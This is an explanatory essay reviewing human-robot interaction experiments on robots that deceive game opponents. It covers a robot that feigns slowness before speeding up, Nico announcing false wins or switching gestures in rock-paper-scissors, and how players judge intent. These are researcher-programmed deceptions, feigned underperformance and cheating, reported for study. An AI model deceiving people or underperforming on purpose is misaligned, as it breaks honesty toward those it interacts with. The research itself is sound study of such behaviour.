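# Whether people notice when a game-playing robot deceives them

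## Deception in games and what it means to notice it

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. Since 2010, a few HRI groups have programmed robots to mislead the people who play games with them. Some robots played below their real ability and then stopped holding back. Others changed a move after the opponent had shown theirs, announced the wrong winner, feinted, or gave bad advice. The researchers wanted to know whether people notice the deception, and whether they take it as deliberate or as a fault in the machine.

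Feigned weakness is playing below one's real ability so that the opponent underestimates it. In a game that depends on speed, for example, a robot might move slowly for several rounds, so that the person wins easily and begins to take less care. The robot then makes the strategy switch, meaning that it starts to play at full ability, and wins. Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito built a robot much like this for an experiment in 2010. If the person says afterwards that the robot tricked her, it is unclear whether this counts as noticing the deception, because she found out too late for the knowledge to help her. Her remark also doesn't show whether she thinks that the robot had a plan, that its programmers had one, or that the robot sped up because a sticking motor came free.

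### Deception, error, bluffing and cheating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without words, for example by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A robot can also deceive without words, by moving its arm slowly.

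"Deceive" is also a success verb because, unlike lying, deceiving someone requires that they believe something false. If the opponent never comes to believe that the robot is slow, its programmers have only tried to deceive her. This makes it slightly awkward to ask whether people notice when a robot deceives them, because strictly speaking, anyone who sees through the act immediately was never deceived. It is more practical to count everyone who played against the deceptive robot as deceived, whether or not the act worked.

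The most common objection philosophers raise to this definition is that it should also cover causing someone to keep a false belief. This matters here because many people presumably start a game already thinking that robots are clumsy, so a robot that plays badly on purpose would sustain that belief rather than create it.

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi argue in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* that a robot cannot technically deceive anyone. They consider it an instrument of deception and hold its developers responsible. The definition still applies here, because the experimenters who programmed the slow play intended the false belief. Some researchers use "deception" much more widely, for any show of emotion or human-like feature in a robot. That usage is too broad to distinguish a trick in a game.

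Error differs from deception because it is unintentional. A robot that misreads the player's hand and announces the wrong result may leave her with the same false belief as a robot programmed to misreport it, and the two can look identical to her.

Bluffing is harder to separate, because a bluffer does want the opponent to get something wrong. The difference is that the opponent knows the rules allow it. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's simplified model of poker, in which the first player bets with high hands, bluffs by betting with low ones, and checks with those in between. The second player, who calls if her hand is high enough, can work all this out beforehand. A bet leaves her uncertain about the cards, but she has no false belief about how her opponent plays, whereas a person facing a robot that feigns weakness does.

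Cheating breaks the rules. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* reports one definition of it as deceitful rule breaking and distinguishes it from gamesmanship, which includes trash talk and psychological trickery. Feigned weakness is usually gamesmanship, since few games forbid a player to start slowly. A robot can also cheat without deceiving, for example by openly changing its move after the player has committed to hers. *HAI for Deceiving People* (Terada and Ito, 2011) makes a similar distinction, remarking that a robot in another group's rock-paper-scissors experiment was cheating more than deceiving.

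### What studies measure when they measure noticing

Noticing a deception can mean three things. Noticing in time is recognising the deception before it has taken effect. Noticing afterwards is recognising it only once its result is visible, as the player in the speed game does when she has lost. Intention attribution is an observer's judgement that the agent itself intended the behaviour. None of these guarantees the others. One player may see during the game that something is wrong and blame a loose wire, while another may suspect nothing until the end and then be certain that the robot meant it.

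Esposito and colleagues list eight studies that measured what they call perception of deception, in quite different ways. One study asked players whether anything about the robot's behaviour had seemed unusual and, if so, what. Another asked whether the robot had outwitted them, and a third asked whether they agreed that "the robot did some feints". A study of moving robots recorded how often, and how confidently, people predicted the wrong target. A study of robot smiles asked how happy the smile looked.

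When players predict a robot's moves wrongly, the deception is working, so wrong predictions show that players didn't notice it in time. Players can feel that they lost to a trick only afterwards. Calling something unusual is weaker evidence about noticing than either of these, because a breakdown is also unusual, and a low rating for a smile might mean only that the smile was badly made. What "participants perceived the deception" means in this literature therefore depends on what the researchers asked.

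### Fault or purpose

To describe how people judge whether a robot's behaviour is a fault or deliberate, researchers borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. One way, the design stance, is to predict the machine's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell at a glance when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions hold only while the machine works properly, so someone taking this stance treats a surprise as a fault or as a sign that they misunderstood the design.

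The other way is the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. He also described a physical stance, which relies on the laws of nature and which people mostly use when something breaks down. People can switch freely between stances, and in the 1971 paper, taking the intentional stance did not commit anyone to thinking the computer really has beliefs.

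Dennett also remarked that people start by assuming a chess computer is highly rational and lower their estimate wherever its play reveals flaws. A robot that feigns weakness exploits this habit by making deliberate mistakes so that people underestimate it.

Terada and Ito argue that when a robot suddenly plays well, the surprised observer realizes that her way of understanding it has stopped working. From the design stance, she can conclude that she had the wrong rule in mind, or that there has been an accident or a malfunction. They suppose that she turns to intentions only if neither explanation works. They compare her to a buyer who pays for goods that never arrive. The buyer may suspect fraud or a failure in the payment or delivery system, but only suspecting fraud means attributing an intention to someone. They conclude that a person who feels deceived by a robot has thereby attributed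 an intention to it.

That conclusion seems too quick. Dennett mentions systems that their makers design to malfunction after a certain time, so that the malfunction is in a sense part of their proper functioning. A robot programmed to play slowly for a while and then speed up is much the same. A player who says "they programmed it to fool me" feels deceived, and she is right, but she attributes the intention to the programmers, not the robot. Terada and Ito's own account allows for this, since they say that the design stance assigns a purpose to a machine's designer or user. But if a questionnaire offers only "deliberate" and "malfunction", either answer will misrepresent her view. Terada and Ito also wrote in 2011 that they knew of no study that had explicitly tested whether surprise leads people to attribute intentions to robots, so the argument was a hypothesis at that point.

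### Hit rates and false alarms

The share of deceived players who say afterwards that a robot tricked them, called the hit rate, can overstate how many noticed the deception. Suppose 60 of 100 deceived players say so, a hit rate of 60%. Suppose also that 30 of another 100 people say the robot tricked them in a control condition, where it did not deceive anyone. This share is the false alarm rate, here 30%. These people may have resented losing, the robot may have moved jerkily, or the question itself may have led them to suspect a trick. Half of the deceived players' reports might therefore have been made even without any deception.

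Signal detection theory offers a way to put the two rates together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it can serve any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart. Its usual measure is the sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime"), for which teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

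where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the invented players z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78.

d′ is the number of standard deviations between the middles of two bell curves, as a page from McMaster University explains. Suppose one curve shows how suspicious honestly treated players are at the end of the game, and the other, equally wide, shows the same for deceived players. A player says "it tricked me" if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. At a d′ of 0.78, the curves overlap heavily. If one picked a deceived player and an honestly treated player at random, the deceived one would be more suspicious about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

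The same hit rate can go with very different values of d′, and very different hit rates can go with nearly the same one:

| Deceived players who report a trick | Honestly treated players who report a trick | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.78 |
| 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.90 |
| 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.76 |

Only half as many deceived players speak up in the bottom row as in the second because they are less willing to accuse, even though they tell the two kinds of game apart almost equally well. Research on how well people detect lies by other people also has to separate this willingness to accuse from the ability to tell lies from truth.

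Perception laboratories usually calculate d′ for one person over many trials. A player in a robot game often answers only once, so d′ then describes two groups rather than any one player's skill. Its precision also depends on sample size. With 100 players in each group, the 30-point gap between the rates has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. With ten in each group, 6 reports against 3 would give the same d′ of 0.78, but the gap's margin of error would be about 42 points, which is wide enough to include no difference.

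### The experiments so far

Small groups are common in this field. The best overview is the systematic review by Esposito and colleagues, published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for English-language papers that combined "deception" with "robot" or "robotic", and from 439 records they kept 16 studies, dated 2010 to 2023. They included only experiments in which researchers had a robot mislead people on purpose, described its behaviour as deceptive, and measured the effects on those same people. Research has continued since the search closed in early 2024. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) announced a meeting at the robotics conference RO-MAN and a special issue of a journal.

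The review counts 2,663 participants, but 1,565 of them were in a single study of how people judge robots that justify their deceptions, and several of the other studies had between 14 and 48. The sample sizes listed for each study add up to 2,834, which is 171 more than the review's total. One paper on deceptive movement reports two experiments with 120 and 51 people, also 171 in all, so the total probably leaves them out. Many of the 16 studies involve no game. One is a driving simulation in which the robot lies about the police, and another has an exercise coach that claims to have feelings.

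Esposito and colleagues did not pool the studies' results in a meta-analysis because the outcomes varied too much. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and say its most serious weakness is that researchers measured psychological outcomes inconsistently and sometimes ambiguously.

In a between-subjects design, each participant meets only one version of the robot, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, every participant meets all the versions, which requires fewer people, but meeting one version can affect how they respond to the next. The choice of design can affect the results. When different groups each met one version of the exercise coach, people mostly judged the plain version non-deceptive, unlike the versions that talked like a person. When participants compared several versions, the vast majority said that none of them was deceptive.

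On a rating scale, participants mark how strongly they agree with a statement, so a higher average shows a stronger impression but not how many people noticed anything. In the debriefing at the end of a study, researchers explain what was really going on, so anything a participant says about the deception afterward is no evidence that she had noticed it.

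## A robot that pretends to be slow and then speeds up

Darumasan ga Koronda is a Japanese children's game much like red light, green light. One child faces a wall or a tree and chants the game's name, which means roughly "the Daruma doll fell over", while the others creep up from behind. At the end of the chant the child spins round, and anyone still moving is out. Whoever gets close enough to touch the chanter wins. The chanter can say the words at any speed, and much of the skill is in changing speed unexpectedly.

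In Terada and Ito's *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (2011), people played this game with a robot that did the chanting. In each round, the player has to judge how far she can go before the robot turns. Suppose the robot takes six seconds to chant and turn, and she covers half a metre a second. She can walk for five seconds, about two and a half metres, and have a second left to freeze. If the robot then chants and turns in two seconds, it will catch her in mid-step.

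The robot began by chanting and moving slowly. Terada and Ito wanted the player to conclude that it was "unintelligent and unable to chant and move quickly", which is a belief about what the robot can do, not just a guess about what it will do next. Someone playing against a child knows that a slow chanter can always speed up, so a few slow chants don't make her feel safe. But a robot's slowness looks like the limit of its motors. A player who believed this had little reason to be careful, and then the robot suddenly sped up.

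The robot broke no rule, since the chanter may chant at any speed. Esposito and colleagues classify the trick as masking, which means hiding something real, here the robot's speed. They also count it as deception for the robot's own benefit. A robot that loses on purpose to please the player would instead be deceiving for the player's benefit.

### What the players reported

Terada and Ito first presented the experiment, which had twenty participants, in *Can a robot deceive humans?* at a 2010 conference on human-robot interaction. They published an account in Japanese the next year. Their 2012 paper, *An Interaction Model based on fixedness and deviation*, describes the experiment as comparing a robot that kept to a routine in the game with one that departed from its routine.

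The participants rated three statements, which Esposito and colleagues give in English as "You were outwitted by the robot", "The robot moved regularly" and "The robot's motion was predictable". Only the first concerns deception, while the other two measure whether players saw a pattern in the robot's movements and could predict what it would do next. Terada and Ito care about regularity and predictability because they think people tell machines from humans largely by how closely they stick to a routine.

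Players felt more outwitted when the robot changed speed, and they found its motion less predictable. Esposito and colleagues take both results from a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large compared with the scatter in the answers. They give no averages, test values or significance levels, and neither does the abstract of the 2011 paper. They also list no result for how regular the motion seemed. Perhaps that rating didn't change, which would be interesting, because a robot that moves regularly but is still hard to predict might seem to have a plan. But the reviewers may have left the result out.

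The size of the effect is therefore unclear, though the sample size puts some limits on it. If the 20 people formed two groups of ten, the gap between the groups had to be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If everyone played against both versions of the robot, an average change of about 0.47 standard deviations of people's individual changes was enough. The review doesn't record which design Terada and Ito used.

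So if the results were significant, the observed effect was at least moderate and possibly large. But small studies tend to exaggerate effects. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, two groups of ten would detect it less than one time in five, and when they did, the measured gap would be at least almost twice the true one.

The routine robot's speed also matters. If it chanted slowly all the way through, its opponents probably had an easy game, while the robot that sped up caught people out, so the difference in ratings might have come partly from losing. If the routine robot chanted fast from the start, its opponents faced an equally difficult game without the false belief, and the comparison would isolate the deception much better. The paper describes the routine robot as behaving in a fixed way, which fits either version.

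### Whether anyone saw through the slow phase

The robot looks slow until it speeds up, which shows the player that it was never as slow as it looked. Agreeing with "You were outwitted by the robot" is therefore a sign that the player noticed the trick afterwards.

The rating could hardly have measured whether players noticed the trick in time. A player who suspects during the slow rounds that the robot is holding back takes shorter runs, so the fast chant doesn't catch her, and at the end she disagrees that the robot outwitted her. A player who never suspects a trick and thinks that a sticking motor came free may disagree as well. The high ratings would come from people who fell for the trick and then realized what had happened. If anything, a higher average means that fewer people saw through the slow phase.

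To learn whether players suspected the trick before the robot sped up, the experimenters would have needed a measure from the slow rounds. They could have used the distance a player covered during each chant. A player who believes the robot is slow will probably go a little further each time, while one who suspects a trick will leave a safety margin. The experimenters could also have stopped after the slow rounds and asked how fast the robot could chant if it tried, although the question might itself have made people suspicious. Esposito and colleagues list only the three ratings for the 2010 study, and these don't show whether any player saw through the act.

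The wording "You were outwitted by the robot" is also a problem, because it gives players who have just had an unpleasant surprise a description they might never have chosen themselves. This is less damaging than it looks, since the players of the routine robot presumably rated the same statement. If people just tend to agree with any statement they are shown, both averages go up and the gap between them stays about the same.

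The gap could still have another explanation. Of the three statements, only the one about outwitting lets a surprised player report that the robot got the better of her. A player who thinks a fault in the robot made her lose may still agree with that statement because neither of the others comes closer to her view. An open question avoids this problem, and other researchers put one to people who had played Nico, a robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors. Without such answers from Terada and Ito's players, one can't tell what those who agreed had in mind.

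### From surprise to intention

Terada and Ito were mainly interested in what feeling tricked implies about how a person sees the robot. In their abstract, they call this feeling a strong indicator that the person treated the robot as an intentional entity. They explain in their 2011 conference paper that a surprised player who blames a wrong rule or a fault won't feel deceived, so a player who does feel deceived must have attributed the surprise to an intention.

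Psychologists have proposed several features that prompt people to see intentions in a thing, such as moving by itself, pursuing a goal and responding to what others do. Many autonomous robots have all of these, yet people can still treat them as machines without minds. Terada and Ito think people attribute intentions only when they need to, and they don't need to if a rule predicts the behaviour well enough.

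Terada and Ito cite two brain-imaging experiments to connect surprise with intention. A brain region associated with understanding other people's minds responded more strongly in one experiment when volunteers watched someone lift a box of unexpected weight, and in the other when a walker who had gone behind a screen took too long to come out. Terada and Ito grant that these findings only suggest a link between surprise and intention. The volunteers were also watching people, whom they already took to have intentions, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people see a robot.

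The third step explains why a player may find a plan a more attractive explanation than a fault. Terada and Ito point out that a deceiver's behaviour is consistent with its real intention and looks inconsistent only to someone who has assumed a different one. To explain the slow robot's behaviour by a fault, the player has to suppose that something slowed it down and that the problem then cleared up just when this would help it catch her. If she supposes that the robot hid its speed in order to win, that one assumption explains both the slow phase and the fast one.

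The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people feel deceived only when they attribute an intention. People say the weather cheated them without thinking it meant to.

Terada and Ito's later work suggests another gap. In one experiment, people described three animations made to illustrate Dennett's stances. The descriptions fell into four groups, which the researchers then compared with the behaviour of 60 different things. Three groups roughly matched Dennett's stances. The fourth consisted of words such as "complex" and "unpredictable", and it was independent of the group about thinking and deciding. Terada and Ito describe this as an attitude in which the observer gives up trying to understand or predict the thing. A player who meets a sudden speed-up could likewise decide that the robot can't be predicted. The fall in rated predictability fits that response as well as it fits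 the discovery of a plan.

In the 2012 paper, Terada and Ito also make a stronger claim about their result, that participants recognized the robot that departed from its routine as an intentional being. None of the three statements from 2010 mentions intention. If this claim is based on those ratings, it depends on the assumption that anyone who feels outwitted by a robot has attributed an intention to it.

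Terada and Ito leave aside whether a robot can actually have intentions and say that they are concerned only with how a robot appears. They define attributing an intention as something the observer does, whatever happens inside the machine. So even if every step of the argument were sound, the experiment would be evidence about the players, not about whether the robot has intentions.

### What players do after the first surprise

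Terada and Ito compare deception with the story of the boy who cried wolf. Nobody believes a constant liar, so a deceiver has to be honest most of the time, but in a competition an opponent will exploit anyone who is always honest. Deception therefore depends on the proportion of honest moves to treacherous ones. They also observe that a robot stops seeming human as soon as people can reduce its behaviour to a rule. These points suggest that the slow robot's trick won't work for long, because a player who has learned that the robot dawdles and then speeds up has reduced its behaviour to a rule.

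Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, tested something close to this with 85 students at Gifu University. The students played matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each game had six rounds, and the last was worth 20 times as much as each of the others.

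The students thought they were playing online against an opponent they could see on video. Depending on the student, this was a bear-like robot, a small humanoid robot called NAO, a laptop or a person, but the same program chose the moves in every case. For the first three games it followed a simple pattern to the end, such as heads every time, and a student who spotted the pattern could win the valuable last round. In the remaining 12 games it followed a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the sixth, so a student who trusted the pattern could win at most five points and would lose 20. This is a kind of feigned weakness, in which the opponent appeared easy to predict, much as Terada and Ito's robot appeared slow.

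Nearly all the students lost the last round of the fourth game. Unlike a rating given afterwards, this result measures whether they noticed the deception in time, and almost none did. It's hard to see how they could have, since the opponent had done nothing suspicious until then.

From the fifth game on, the students won more than half of the last rounds against every type of opponent, but they won significantly fewer against the person than against any of the three machines. The program did not change its behavior again, so the best strategy was to expect the pattern to break every time. Terada and Yamada conclude that students who faced a machine decided it had a new rule and exploited it, while students who faced a person expected further tricks and varied their choices to protect themselves.

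This counts against the idea that surprising behaviour makes people treat a machine as a schemer. The surprise was the same for everyone, but it seems to have made players wary only when they thought a person was behind it. In a separate survey, 25 students watched the same videos and rated the person well above the machines on a group of items that included having a mind and emotions.

The evidence is indirect, however. Terada and Yamada inferred what the players thought from how often they won, but a player can believe that a machine is trying to trick her and still work out when it will do so. They also didn't ask whether the players felt outwitted in the fourth game. A player might briefly feel that the laptop had tricked her and then come to treat it as a program. In that case Terada and Ito would be right about the moment of surprise, even though the impression didn't last.

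In a smaller study, the same group asked about fault and purpose separately. In *ロボットの振舞いの複雑さが意図性認知に与える影響* (roughly, "How the complexity of a robot's behaviour affects the perception of intention"), Imamura, Terada and Takahashi (2015) had 22 people steer a wheeled robot to three goals by pressing coloured buttons. In the simple mode, each button always produced the same movement. In the complex mode, each button stood for a goal, and the robot moved towards that goal from wherever it was, so the same button could produce different movements. After ten presses in the main task, the buttons' meanings changed without warning.

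The participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7, including ones about whether they felt that the robot had broken, that the rule for its movements had changed, that it was refusing their commands and that it had betrayed them. Terada and Ito's experiment gave players no way to draw these distinctions.

The results were mostly negative. In one experiment, ten participants chose their own mode. Those with the complex robot agreed more strongly that it was refusing commands, with an average of 3.50 against 1.67 for the simple robot. But 3.50 is still below the middle of the scale, and these averages are only possible with groups of four and six people. Ratings for "broken" and "betrayed" didn't differ significantly. In the other experiment, the experimenters picked the mode for 12 participants, and no rating differed significantly between the two robots.

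Imamura and colleagues suggest that people may be more inclined to see intentions in a robot whose behaviour they chose or liked, but with groups this small the difference could also be chance. The study had no control condition in which the buttons kept their meaning, so we can't tell how much the sudden change itself contributed. The researchers also asked people to describe their feelings in their own words but don't report the answers.

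### The robot or its makers

Even if a player is sure that somebody meant to deceive her, that somebody may not be the robot. Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that it can't be, because a robot does not own its actions. Some human is always responsible for them, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who put the robot to use. Sætra compares a deceptive robot to an elaborate costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. Designers remain responsible even when nobody can foresee what their machine will do, because they chose to make it unpredictable. Esposito and colleagues draw on Sætra when they say that a robot is only an instrument of deception.

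Sætra also thinks we should understand a deception by looking more at its effect on the person deceived than at the deceiver's intention. On this approach, Terada and Ito were right to ask the players. A player's beliefs and feelings can show that a deception took place, but not who carried it out.

Sætra sees a betrayal only where people had reason to expect the truth, and makes an exception for games built on deceit. Darumasan ga Koronda is partly such a game, because everyone expects the chanter to change speed. But players don't usually expect the chanter to hide what it can do. Whether a player has grounds to complain about the slow robot depends on which of these expectations we consider.

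In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) sees no major obstacle to a robot's intending to deceive. He says most scholars agree that doing something intentionally requires wanting to bring it about, or some similar attitude, and some awareness that one is bringing it about. A machine can at least in principle have goals, and it can represent a statement as true or false. Kneer is still cautious about using words such as "believes" and "desires" for a robot's states.

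Kneer links the capacity for deception to a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know and want. Terada and Ito's trick doesn't require one, because a program can run slowly and then quickly without representing the player's beliefs. The experimenters did have those beliefs in mind, so even by Kneer's standard they are more likely than the robot to be the deceivers.

Kneer tested what ordinary people say in a preregistered experiment, recording his plan before he collected the data. After exclusions he had 333 participants, all in the United States. Each read a story about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk and is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want visitors, and he replies that she isn't in the hotel. This is false in half the stories, but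 in the other half the manager has just gone out, so Ken accidentally tells the truth.

When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. Kneer also asked whether Ken intended to deceive the guest. Estimates from his statistical model imply that about 85% said yes for the robot and 83% for the human, a difference well within chance. The gap was larger when the statement happened to be true, with about 97% thinking that the human had intended to deceive and about 78% thinking that the robot had. People didn't blame the robot significantly less than the human.

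So most people are willing to say that a robot lied and meant to deceive, which gives some support to Terada and Ito. If people say this about a robot in a story, they may well mean it when they say that a robot outwitted them in a game.

The support is limited because the story tells participants so much. It states that Ken thinks the manager is in her office and describes the robot as capable of making decisions, so participants only had to choose the word for what someone with those thoughts had done. A player facing the slow robot has to work out whether there are any thoughts behind its movements. The answers were also yes or no, so participants who believed that the robot's programmers had arranged the lie could not say so.

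Perhaps people used the word "lied" loosely, as one might say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city. Kneer mentions earlier research in which he and a colleague let people say that a machine had only "knowledge" in quotation marks, and most still attributed knowledge in the full sense. But he also cites another researcher's study in which people reasoned about robots much as they do about humans while refusing to say outright that robots have minds. It therefore remains uncertain how literally people meant "lied".

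Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked the question that Kneer's format left out. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories. In one, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a shop robot complains that it will be sore after carrying a couch, although it can't feel anything. In the third, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films while it works, including when the guest is there.

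The participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100. They also had to explain, in an open question, whether they thought anyone else in the scenario had been deceptive. They rated the secret filming as the most deceptive of the three behaviours and approved of it least. It was also the case in which they often named someone besides the robot, and Rosero and colleagues conclude that people see this kind of deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot.

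The filming is what philosophers call hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals an ability or internal state that it has. A robot that conceals its speed fits the same definition. If people reacted to both cases alike, many of the players who agreed that Terada and Ito's robot had outwitted them would also have pointed to its programmers if asked about them. For those players at least, feeling deceived would then be weaker evidence that they attributed an intention to the robot.

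Still, the two cases differ in ways that could change the answer. Asking whether "anyone else" was deceptive prompts people to think of someone, just as a statement about outwitting prompts them to agree. People who name the designers may also hold the robot responsible. A cleaning robot has no use for the video, so the guest in the story has an obvious reason to suspect that someone else wanted it. In a children's game the robot itself wins, so a player who has just lost to it has less reason to think of anybody else.

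## A robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors

In 2010, the year of Terada and Ito's experiment, Elaine Short, Justin Hart, Michelle Vu and Brian Scassellati of Yale University published *No fair!! An interaction with a cheating robot*. Their humanoid robot, Nico, played rock-paper-scissors, in which two players count aloud and then each show one of three hand gestures. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical gestures tie. Both players must show their hands at the same moment, because a player who sees the other's gesture first can always beat it.

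Nico played in one of three ways. In the control condition, it followed the rules and announced every result correctly. In the verbal cheat, it lost some rounds but announced that it had won them. In the action cheat, it saw the player's gesture and then changed its own to a winning one. Esposito and colleagues report 73 participants, all university students. Each met only one version, so if the groups were about equal in size, each had about 24 people.

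Terada and Ito's slow robot misled players about itself, whereas Nico misrepresented who had won a round the player had just watched. If she showed rock and Nico showed scissors, she is unlikely to believe that Nico won just because it says so. The action cheat is even easier to see, because Nico changes its hand in front of her. Strictly speaking, Nico probably deceived very few people, which fits Terada and Ito's remark that it was cheating more than deceiving.

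This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people can see through a hidden trick. Nearly everyone can tell that something has gone wrong, but they explain it differently, so the experiment is better suited than the one with the slow robot to finding out whether people take a trick as deliberate or as a fault.

### Cheating or a mistake

After the game, players answered a questionnaire that *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) later reused unchanged. They first answered open questions about how the robot had behaved, what, if anything, had seemed unusual about its behaviour, how well it had played, and whether they would like to play again. They then rated the robot on qualities such as "fair" and "honest".

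The order matters because asking players to rate a robot's honesty first tells them that honesty is at issue. Unlike Terada and Ito's statement about being outwitted, the question about unusual behaviour doesn't hint at deception. But it is so broad that a player in the control condition could reasonably say yes, since playing a humanoid robot is itself unusual. The useful part of the answer is therefore the player's description of what was unusual.

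Players who had seen Nico change its hand mostly called this cheating. According to Esposito and colleagues, they typically thought that the robot wanted to win and had planned how to. Players who had heard Nico announce the wrong winner more often called it a mistake. They suggested that the robot had misclassified a gesture, or that there was a flaw in its design or programming. In Dennett's terms, players mostly took the intentional stance when Nico changed its hand and the design stance when it announced the wrong winner.

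Short and colleagues also counted the active and passive verbs in players' explanations. Esposito and colleagues explain that active verbs imply the robot has a will, while passive verbs suit objects that don't act on the world. For instance, a player might write that Nico "switched to paper to beat me" (active) or "was confused by my hand" (passive). Players tended to describe the action cheat with active verbs and the verbal cheat with passive ones.

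Counting verbs has the advantage that players don't know what the researchers are looking for. But people often use active verbs for machines without thinking the machines have a will, as when they say a printer "ate" a page. The count also depends on what the robot did. If its hand moves from scissors to paper, "it changed its hand" is the obvious description, whatever the player thinks about the robot's mind. If the robot makes a wrong announcement instead, there is no such movement to describe.

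Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging than honest play did. Players were also much more likely to attribute bad character traits to the robot when they clearly identified its behaviour as cheating, which happened mainly with the action cheat. Esposito and colleagues report the direction of these results without percentages. They don't say what share of players noticed each cheat, or how many players of the honest robot also reported something odd, so readers can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate for Nico.

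Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) found in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* that players in both cheating conditions rated the game with Nico as less fair and less honest than players in the control condition did. Even the verbal cheat lowered the honesty ratings, although players more often called it a mistake. A minority who suspected a lie may have pulled the average down. Or players may have meant that the game was unfair, as a football match can be when the referee makes an innocent error.

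### Why a false announcement looks like an error

The verbal cheat was just as convenient for the robot as the action cheat, so convenience alone doesn't explain why players called the action cheat deliberate rather than a fault.

Suppose a fault sometimes makes Nico's hand jump to one of the other two gestures, and both players choose their gestures at random. Each jump then has six equally likely results. A loss can become a tie or a win, a tie can become a loss or a win, and a win can become a tie or a loss. Only one of the six turns a loss into a win, so if the hand jumps twice in a game, the chance that both jumps do this is one in 36.

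If Nico's hand works properly but the robot sometimes misreads the player's gesture as one of the other two, the result it announces can change in the same six ways, again equally often. Two false announcements that both turn a loss into a win are therefore as suspicious as two changes of hand that do the same. Players nevertheless explained the announcements and the hand changes differently, so they can't have relied mainly on whom the errors favoured.

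Perhaps participants judged the robot by the faults they knew machines to have. Anyone who has used speech recognition knows that computers misclassify things, but few people have seen a mechanical hand malfunction by forming a different, valid gesture. Participants therefore had an innocent explanation for the verbal cheat but not for the action cheat.

Players may also excuse a robot's false announcement more easily than one from a machine without a body. In *Robots Playing Fair*, Biswas and Murray compared playing rock-paper-scissors against Pepper, a humanoid robot, with playing against Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Their 71 participants trusted Pepper significantly more. People might give a machine they trust more the benefit of the doubt when it names the wrong winner, although this comparison doesn't test that directly.

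Nico also moved more in the action cheat than in the other two conditions because it made an extra gesture. Movement by itself can make things look alive. In the psychologist Albert Michotte's experiments in the 1940s, people watched one square approach another, which then moved quickly away. They saw the squares as living things with intentions and desires. Nico's players might likewise have seen a purpose in the extra movement rather than in the cheating.

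Yasuda and colleagues point out that such impressions faded once Michotte's shapes stopped moving towards goals. Nico's players answered their questionnaire after the game ended, well after the cheat, and still described the robot as an agent, meaning something that intentionally makes things happen. This makes movement a less likely explanation, but a vivid movement could still affect what people remember and write afterwards.

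### Changing the hand to win, to lose or to tie

In *Evidence that robots trigger a cheating detector in humans* (2015), Alexandru Litoiu, Daniel Ullman, Jason Kim and Brian Scassellati kept the robot's movement the same and varied what it gained. In every version, the robot changed its hand after the players had shown their gestures. It changed to a winning gesture in one version, to a losing gesture in another, from a win to a tie in a third, and from a loss to a tie in a fourth.

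Yasuda and colleagues report that players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other three versions. This showed in both their reactions during the game and what they said about the robot afterwards. If extra movement makes a robot look like an agent, all four versions should have done so about equally. The change of hand also stood out more to players when it went against them than when it went in their favour.

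A change from paper to rock is equally visible whoever benefits. If players mention it mainly when it makes them lose the round, a player who doesn't mention it when asked about unusual behaviour may have seen it and thought it not worth reporting, or taken it for a glitch and forgotten it. Either way, the number of people who report a deception depends on whether it hurt them as well as on how easy it was to see.

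The result also shows that surprise alone was not enough. A robot that changes a winning hand to a losing one is as unexpected as one that cheats to win, and arguably stranger. *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023) cites earlier work that lists both cheating and unpredictable behaviour among the things that incline people to attribute mental states to robots. In Litoiu and colleagues' experiment, all the changes of hand were unpredictable, but cheating to win had an effect that the others did not.

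Litoiu and colleagues varied only the action cheat, so their experiment doesn't explain why Nico's players forgave the verbal one. Testing that would require a robot that sometimes announces false defeats as well as false victories. If players called both mistakes equally often, they would probably be blaming a faulty camera for both.

### A detector for cheats

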